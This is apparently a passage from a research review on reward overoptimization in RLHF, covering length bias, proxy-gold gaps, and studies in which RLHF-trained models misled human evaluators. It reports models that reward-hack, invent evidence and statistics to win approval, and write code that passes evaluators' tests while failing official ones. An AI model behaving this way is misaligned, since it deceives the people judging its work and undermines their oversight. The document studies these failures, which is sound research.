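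We can't infer much about the averages from one riddle, but it illustrates a limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their design measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want, including through any mistakes it learned from raters.

The gold model may also make the same errors as the proxy. In the original experiment, both had the GPT-3 architecture, and the gold model's labels were the proxies' only training signal for quality. If both overrate a confident tone, a policy that starts to sound more confident will seem to improve, as it would if human raters made the same mistake.

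In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, the gold model gave its verdicts directly and came from the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so it may have favoured policies trained by direct judges. When they had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the direct judge's policy 42 times (52.5%), which is too close to an even split to confirm that policy's advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by the direct judge began with the same line. The gold model rated that policy highly, but a person reading several of its stories would soon notice the repetition.

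The best remedy is a measure of quality that does not come from the gold model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization relied on synthetic settings, and adds a test with GPT-4o in place of human judges. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3, a model from another developer, compare its answers with the SFT model's. Under ordinary PPO, the proxy reward kept rising while the policy's win rate fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured quality without a model as judge by using school mathematics problems with known answers. The share of correct answers rose and then fell as n increased.

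The rise and fall is therefore not an artefact of gold models. However, the values of a and b are specific to one proxy, one gold model and one set of prompts, so a team cannot take a safe value of n or of the KL divergence from a published curve and apply it to its own system.

### When an imperfect proxy does no harm

Optimising an imperfect reward need not eventually make answers worse, though Gao and colleagues' curves can give the impression that it must. Wahi gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks answers in the same order as the true reward, so choosing the highest-scoring answer never does harm.

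Best-of-n uses only the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues therefore look at how average true quality changes from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top, which leads to four possible outcomes:

- If quality improves all the way up, a larger n always helps.
- If it improves up to some rank and worsens above it, the gain can rise and then fall.
- If it worsens at first and improves near the top, answers can get worse before they get better.
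- If it worsens all the way up, any optimisation does harm.

Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking "inevitable", but it does not occur in the first of these outcomes. They also state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. This is too general, because the curve can have several peaks if quality rises and falls repeatedly along the ranking. Still, when n is very large, the outcome depends on the answers at the very top of the ranking.

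They demonstrated this with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the answers it scored highest, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the fault affected only the top 5% of answers, ordinary best-of-n did noticeably worse than a more cautious selection rule once n reached about 50. To find such a fault before training, a team should have people judge the answers with the highest proxy scores, because a random sample will contain very few of them.

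## Rewarding nothing but length

RLHF usually makes a model's answers longer. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted statistically for the length of their summaries, but this cannot show what rewarding only length would have produced. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested that directly by replacing the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens. The resulting models beat the SFT model about as often as models from ordinary RLHF did.

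They used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one, and the researchers used 100,000 pairs.
- RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies with no human labels. A language model wrote both replies, with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the one that counts as worse.

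PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward rose too. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged between 0.55 and 0.72, depending on the dataset, so a policy could increase its reward just by writing longer answers.

### Comparing answers of similar length

To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers of the SFT model and the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, to estimate how much the reward rose among answers of about the same length. They called this the non-length reward gain.

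Here is an invented example with only two buckets.

| Answers | Reward before training | Reward after training | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| Long | 1.0 | 1.1 | 20% | 80% |

The average reward is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 before training and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.90 after, a total gain of 0.70. Within each bucket the reward rose by 0.10, so the non-length reward gain is 0.10, or 14% of the total. The other 0.60 arose because the policy now writes long answers far more often.

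In the real experiment, the non-length share was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack differed because its SFT model already wrote answers close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain from length. Technical answers may also depend more on their content.

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because answers more than doubled in length, so few length buckets held many answers from both models. The researchers repeated the analysis on policies trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The non-length share was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. On WebGPT and RLCD, length still accounted for more than four fifths of the gain.

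This test concerns only the reward. If longer answers really are better, the reward models may have been right to favour them.

### Replacing the reward model with a formula

In the length-only runs, an answer y earned the reward

R(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |,

where L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1. On WebGPT, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, and so does one of 234. The formula ignores the question and every word of the answer. The KL penalty stayed in place, however.

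Singhal and colleagues also tried a baseline with no training, which drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. They judged the answers with AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters using OpenAI's language models. It compared each method's answers with the SFT model's on 500 new prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
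|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the trained reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula serves as a control for the trained reward model. If training with the reward model had improved much that the judges value beyond length, the resulting policy should have won clearly more often than the one trained with the formula, and it did not. The experiment could have missed a small advantage, because with 500 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and because each policy's answers were compared with the SFT model's rather than with the other policy's.

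The longest-of-eight baseline tests whether the judges simply prefer longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD they apparently do not, because the policies trained on length won more often than the baseline did, even though their answers were shorter. Training on the formula must have changed something besides length. On Stack, picking the longest answer worked almost as well as any training, so a preference for length could explain the whole result.

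Without the KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became even longer but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy learns to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, some of the improvement may come from further training near the SFT model's own style, regardless of the reward. Their experiment had no control condition to test this, such as the random rewards researchers later used in mathematics training.

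### Whether the longer answers were better

One objection to the experiment is that longer answers can be more informative, and the paper's examples partly support it. Asked in a WebGPT question which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The RLHF policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed why a magnet cannot separate the other mixtures. But when asked why adults do not roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory, and the policy added several more reasons before deciding that staying in bed was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

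*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly distinguishes how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains. Some of the policies' extra text probably added useful information. That would make the gain more genuine, but it would not show that the reward model contributed much, since a formula containing no human judgments did about as well.

The simulated judges may also favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. The longest-of-eight baseline only partly addresses this, because the judges may favour features that tend to accompany length, such as lists or a thorough tone. If so, the win rates of both the ordinary RLHF policy and the length-only policy are inflated. Biased judges could also have hidden a real difference between the two policies, for example if the reward model had made answers more accurate and the judges had missed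 it. The experiment did not include careful human judges, who could have settled this.

The reward models were weak, too. They agreed with 61.5% of new preferences on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1%. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate. The finding therefore applies to these helpfulness datasets, and a reward model that had learned more might easily beat the formula. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, it slightly favoured shorter answers, and PPO did not lengthen the policy's output.

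The researchers traced the problem to how the reward models learned. For most training pairs, the scores of the two responses stayed close together throughout training. The models became confident mostly on pairs where they followed the rule "longer is better", including pairs where that rule gave the wrong answer. They seem to have learned about length from a few easy examples and learned little from the rest.

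### What the fixes cost

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from getting longer. They compared each new policy with the standard PPO policy, so a win rate below 50% means that the judges preferred the standard policy's answers more often.

Tripling the KL penalty lowered the win rate to between 43% and 45%. Rescaling the rewards to a steady average and spread barely lowered it on WebGPT, where the policy won 49% of comparisons and its answers were 128 tokens long instead of 230, but on RLCD the policy won only 41%. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. Leaving long answers out of the training updates had the same effect on Stack and RLCD. Every run that learned still produced longer answers than the SFT model.

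Changing the preference data sometimes worked better. The researchers balanced the data by discarding pairs until preferred answers were longer as often as they were shorter. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was only 52.6% accurate, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed. On Stack, however, the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence of an improvement that length cannot explain, because the judges preferred much shorter answers.

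Another method added pairs in which the "worse" answer came from a different question. This weakened the correlation with length on every dataset without reducing accuracy. The resulting policy won 58% of comparisons on Stack but only 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD, and no other fix worked on all three datasets either.

### Length-controlled win rates

A developer who only wants to compare finished models can correct for length in the evaluation instead of in training. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. Before the correction, the benchmark was easy to manipulate. The baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition, but telling it to be concise lowered this to 22.9%, and telling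 it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

Their correction is a logistic regression like the one Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, with an added term for the instruction x. For model m and baseline b,

log-odds that the judge prefers m = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the effect of length, which the researchers estimate separately for each model. The function tanh levels off, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the fifth hundred. The last term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

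As in the 2020 adjustment, they set the length term to zero, then average the predictions over all instructions. If the log-odds of a win on a typical instruction are 0.6, and length contributes 0.5 of that, the ordinary win rate would be about 65% and the length-controlled one about 52%.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a suggestive increase (p = 0.07). Public leaderboards have since made similar adjustments for style.

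The corrected win rate can be gamed because it is a prediction about answers the model never wrote. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

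Like the 2020 adjustment, the method can remove the benefit of useful detail, so it is the right measure only if the extra length has no value to users.

### Separating length from quality in the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove length from the reward before the policy could exploit it. Their reward model has two outputs, or "heads", one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two has to predict people's choices through the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Training also minimises

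| corr(r_Q, length) | − corr(r_L, length),

which pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. A further term keeps the two heads from relying on the same internal features. After this stage the researchers discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

The experiments started from Vicuna-7B, an openly available chatbot, and used about 22,000 human comparisons. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 in an ordinary reward model to −0.03 in the quality head, while accuracy on new comparisons fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%.

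The quality head still favored longer answers. When people had preferred the shorter of two answers, it scored that answer higher only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. Together with the paper's other accuracy figures, this implies that the quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model did so in about 78%, whereas people preferred the longer answer in 66%. The near-zero correlation pools answers to many different questions, so it can hide a tendency to score the longer of two answers to the same question higher.

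A correlation also measures only a straight-line relationship. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token therefore tends to correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

To evaluate ODIN, Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, so they did not have to estimate the effect of length. The rival policies were trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Eight college students judged answers to 60 prompts for each pair of policies. They preferred ODIN's policies in every comparison, by the widest margin at the longest length, 260 tokens. The study was small, but unlike the experiment on the length formula, it used human judges, who were instructed to value brevity.

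### Length bias since 2025

Answers still grow during RLHF. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The average answer on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward that took length into account, the average rose only to 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This newer model did not need longer answers to improve greatly on an automatic benchmark.

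Longer output does not always mean that the scorer rewards length. While training *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia saw output lengthen rapidly, but mostly in the model's private reasoning, which was not part of the reward model's input. Nvidia still added a length control to save computation on needless reasoning.

Some newer reward models penalise length instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. All five failed this test. The oldest favoured wordy answers. The developers of several recent models had selected training data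 to remove that preference, but these models marked wordy answers down so much that they chose the wrong answer more often.

Results for LLM judges vary with the test:

- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%.
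- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but warned against generalising from its single rubric and its one way of measuring length.
- *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that judges penalise obvious filler, while many favour elaborate answers over terse ones of equal quality. The strongest judges were close to neutral.

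These findings are compatible if most judges now recognise padding but some still reward text that only looks substantive. The 74% also overstates the bias if some of the longer summaries were better. An experimenter should test whether judges punish padding as well as whether they reward it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that padding the worse answer exposes only judges that reward padding, so they also padded the better answer.

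Length can also be a symptom of another fault in the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it examined went to criteria that an answer meets by including something. A policy can meet more of these criteria by adding material. Training did lead to longer answers with more incorrect claims, but the analysis does not prove that the rubrics caused this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the role of length directly. Training on a medical rubric had made answers less appropriate, and a variant with 42% shorter answers was no better.

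Penalising length can make a model more confident but less accurate on some questions. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, four times each. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In the control runs, which had no penalty, trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline, not RLHF alone.

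Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words and reward models already tend to give it lower scores. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without shifting the policy towards another. Showing this would require measuring features such as confidence and flattery in the trained policy's own answers.

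## Wrong answers that people approved, and an attempt to repeat the result

Human ratings cannot reveal a mistake that the raters share, and the simulated judges in the length experiments had the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. After RLHF, people approved more of a model's answers, including many more of the wrong ones, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. In 2025 a second team reran part of the study and found that, on one of the two tasks, the model had seen less than a tenth of a typical text before answering questions about it.

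### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The researchers could therefore measure the proxy reward, human approval and true quality separately.

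They started from SFT models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and trained them with PPO on three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, a simple rule gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests.

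The programming rule replaced a reward model because there were too few human judgments to train one. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, and the rule imitates that habit. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between true correctness and the evaluators' verdicts.

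For the human study, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, after screening out candidates who were careless or agreed with the model blindly. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which model had written an answer, and never judged the same question twice.

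### Approval rose and correctness did not

Each task used 250 questions. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

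The main result, in the last column, is that the share of wrong answers evaluators accepted rose after training by 24.1 percentage points in the first setting and 18.3 in programming. These rates cover only the questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, about 100 per task, so the increase cannot come from the trained model failing on different questions. If each answer received one verdict, the standard error of each increase is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three.

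The other two columns reveal something about the correct answers. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f,

error rate = a·(1 − t) + (1 − a)·f.

Subtracting the error rate from the approval rate leaves a(2t − 1), which does not depend on f. If a stays constant, any change in this difference must come from t. In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so evaluators approved correct programs about as often as before, and the extra approval went to wrong ones. With the task-specific reward model, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0, so evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers. This suggests that the arguments had become harder to judge in general, as well as more persuasive when wrong.

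Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators or a lack of effort could explain the results. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual evaluators in the three settings, though the last result, from only ten programmers, was barely significant (p = 0.049). Readers used their full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

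Both reading models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

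### A control trained on correctness

Accuracy would also stay flat if the training code were broken or the models could not learn the task. To rule out these explanations, Wen and colleagues trained the same models again with a reward for true correctness, and evaluators judged the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than in the main runs. The researchers concluded that their RLHF code worked and that flaws in the original rewards had taught the models to mislead people.

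This is a good control arm because only the reward changed, but it has two weaknesses on the reading task. The new reward did not depend on the argument, so training gave the model no incentive to argue well. Evaluators also often marked its answers "unsure", which counted as disapproval. Poor arguments may therefore explain some of the drop in accepted wrong answers. The programming result is stronger evidence, because there the answer is the program itself, and evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

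The second weakness is that the control's reward came from an answer key. The control therefore shows that the policy could improve when correct answers were reliably rewarded, but not that the reward models in the main runs could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

### What the policy and the reward model could see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) began as an attempt, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, to extend the study to AI feedback. When the researchers reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, they reproduced the original pattern, with the proxy reward rising and accuracy falling slightly.

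They then noticed that the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The SFT model from the original project already chose B for 88.5% of questions. On a two-option test, a policy that always picks the same letter scores about 50%, whatever it has learned about reading.

The training code explained this behaviour. It cut every story to its first 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can take 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. This is one model's estimate, but GPT-4o picked the correct option from the full stories more than 90% of the time, so the true figures are unlikely to be very different.

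The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's response, without any of the story, so they could judge how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The policy usually had to guess and was then rewarded for defending the guess well. Accuracy therefore had little chance of rising, and its failure to rise is little evidence about ordinary RLHF.

This seems to conflict with the control, in which correctness improved. If the control used the same shortened stories, about one question in eight was still answerable, and some wrong options may be implausible even to someone who has not read the story. A policy trained on feedback from an answer key could learn to answer those questions and rule out those options.

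The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect there. The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training can produce errors people miss. But its reward was designed to check very little, so the result does not show how often training with a learned reward model would produce such errors.

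### The corrected run and the ablation

For their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They needed a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer instead of justifying its choice afterwards. The proxy reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. Their training curve starts lower, at 36%, probably because the policy at first often ran out of tokens before answering.

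Because three things had changed at once, they also ran an ablation, which removes one change to see what it contributed. They shortened the policy's stories again and hid the story from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts.

| Run | Story | Model and prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the original | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Llama 2, answer first | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
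| Corrected | Complete for both | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Reward and accuracy both rose |
| Ablation | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Accuracy near chance, no reward hacking reported |

The corrected run and the ablation differ only in how much of the story the models saw, and this difference had a large effect on accuracy. The rerun and the ablation were missing the same information, but only the rerun showed reward hacking. Truncation alone was therefore not enough to cause the hacking, and the new model or the new prompts must have helped to remove it. This contradicts Chandna and colleagues' statement that the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information.

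A fourth run, with the old model and prompts but the full story, would show whether hacking can occur without truncation. Most of the stories are too long for Llama 2, but a team could use excerpts that contain the answer. The team could also test the new model and the new prompts separately, which the researchers did not do, partly because each run took eight A100 chips about three days. The new prompts are a plausible cause. They describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, and they instruct the reward model to distrust quotations that fail. If the checker also ran in the ablation, inventing evidence would no longer have earned more reward, even for a policy that could not find the answer.

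The ablation is also weak evidence that hacking disappeared. Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking only when the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell. A policy that guesses between two options scores about 50%, so its accuracy has little room to fall. Even in the original experiment, accuracy dropped only from about 52% to 50%. A policy could stay at 50% while learning to defend its guesses more persuasively, and this would not count as reward hacking under their definition.

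The team did not repeat the study's human evaluation, so they could not show whether the new policies misled people. They also tested only one of the three settings. Their work undermines the claim that the reading result reflects a standard RLHF pipeline, but the measured rise in accepted wrong answers still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The team accepts that human feedback can reward misleading answers, and says this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

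### The reply on realism and limited information

The original team stood by its conclusion in a published reply. It said that it had deliberately built flaws into the reward models but had not intended the model to deceive people. It had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. The team described the study as a "model organism", a model that researchers build to display a fault so that they can study it. It argued that popular reinforcement learning software often truncates long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same. The team also said that hiding the story from the reward model represented human supervisors who have no time to check a long article.

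The point about supervisors is partly right. An evaluator reading 250 words a minute can read about 750 words in three minutes, roughly a fifth of a typical story. But the evaluator can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The reply cites earlier experiments in which judges also lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had help, including verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing debater.

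The original paper also gave readers little chance to assess this choice, because it presented the pipeline as standard. A table in its appendix lists the inputs to both the reward model and the policy without the story. But the code supplied part of the story to the policy, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

Cutting the text the policy reads is harder to defend, because a supervisor who has no time to read a document usually oversees a model that has read all of it. Neither team ran the realistic experiment, which would give the full story to the policy but not to the reward model.

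Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) came closer in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which also used QuALITY. They trained a version of Llama 3 to persuade a judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo. The Llama model was given the whole story, but the judge saw only the quotations that model chose. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when two copies of the model learned to argue against each other, but it did not improve when the model argued alone and became more persuasive.

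The policy that argued alone had to defend an assigned side, which was correct half the time, so the experiment cannot show whether a policy free to choose would have learned to pick the right answer. The policy that always answered B in the rerun was in a similar position, since its side was fixed before it read the question.

### Later experiments with AI judges

No one appears to have repeated the human study so far. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and several kinds of misleading language, such as weasel words. But it compares a model before and after training, with no control arm to show which part of the training was responsible. The closest later experiments use AI judges on mathematics problems, where researchers can check the answers exactly and compare the judge's reward with a reward for correctness.

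In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model at Google DeepMind on problems similar to those in an American school competition. A smaller Gemini model judged each solution without a reference answer. The judge's reward kept rising, while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The same model, trained with an answer checker instead of the judge, peaked at 77.3%.

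This experiment avoids both faults of the reading study. The answer-checker run shows that the policy had more to learn, and the judge saw the full problem and solution. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, so it had some ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The decline in accuracy is therefore good evidence of reward hacking. But the judge was an AI, so the experiment does not show whether people would have accepted the same solutions.

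*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a larger gap between approval and accuracy. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered 1,319 school mathematics problems and judged its own answers, and Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers, up from 71.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The low accuracy was part of the design, because the answer format left the model little room to reason. In the notation used earlier, approval exceeds accuracy by

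(1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t),

which can never be more than 1 − a. A policy that is right 20% of the time leaves room for a gap of up to 80 points, and one that is right 84% of the time leaves room for only 16. When Zhou let models reason normally, the gap was between 9 and 13 points. Restricting what a policy can do, by cutting its text or its reasoning, therefore makes large gaps possible that a normal setup would rule out.

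Zhou also ran a control with exact-match rewards, keeping the algorithm and data the same. It raised accuracy by only 3 points and left the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth almost unchanged, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is weak evidence of hacking. The evidence of hacking is the rise in acceptance, which the control did not reproduce.

The judge could also have given better verdicts. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when Zhou asked it to rework the problem while checking an answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first.

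### Checking that the task can be solved

Before a team interprets flat accuracy as reward hacking, it should show that accuracy could have risen. Sometimes a simple calculation is enough. If a share s of two-option questions is answerable from what the policy sees, and the policy guesses on the rest, its best possible accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2.

For the shortened validation stories, s was about 0.136, which gives a ceiling of about 57%. The original policy started at about 52%, so even perfect learning would have added only about 5 points. With 250 questions, the standard error of one accuracy measurement is about 3 points, so the team could easily have missed such a gain. The ceiling is approximate because a policy may sometimes guess the more plausible option without having read the relevant part.

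A team can estimate s by asking people or a strong model to answer from exactly the text the policy receives. The team should take that text from the end of the data pipeline, after any truncation. Reading twenty of the policy's actual inputs would have revealed the missing stories before training began.

The other way to establish that accuracy could have risen is to train a control arm on correctness, as Wen and colleagues did. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows why each policy needs its own. Two Qwen2.5 models learned school mathematics from several AI judges. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. Wang then repeated the training with a reward for correct answers:

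- The policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve with the judges was due to the judges' rewards.
- The policy with 0.5 billion parameters gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no improvement at all. Its flat accuracy under the strongest judge is therefore no evidence against that judge.

A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than a flat curve. With the two weakest judges, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with one and 2% with the other. With the correctness reward, it was still 32% after the same number of steps. The judges' rewards must therefore have caused the declines, even though the policy could learn little from a perfect reward. The control used only two runs per policy, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

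Accuracy during training can also overstate improvement. With one of Wang's judges, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one. When the policies gave their single most probable answer, the gains were 0.4 and 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The random samples had mostly become more like the answers that were already most probable. The same thing happened under the correctness reward, so a team should measure accuracy in the same way before and after training, and in every arm.

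A correctness reward tests only the policy, so the grader needs a separate check. A team can collect correct and wrong answers from the starting policy and measure how often the grader scores a correct one above a wrong one. This rate is called AUC, and a value of 0.5 means the grader cannot tell them apart. Before training, Wang's judges had AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89, and those with lower values generally ended up accepting more wrong answers. On the reading task, the team could have computed AUC with and without showing the reward model the story, to see how much the missing text mattered.

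## Live user tests that favoured a flattering chatbot

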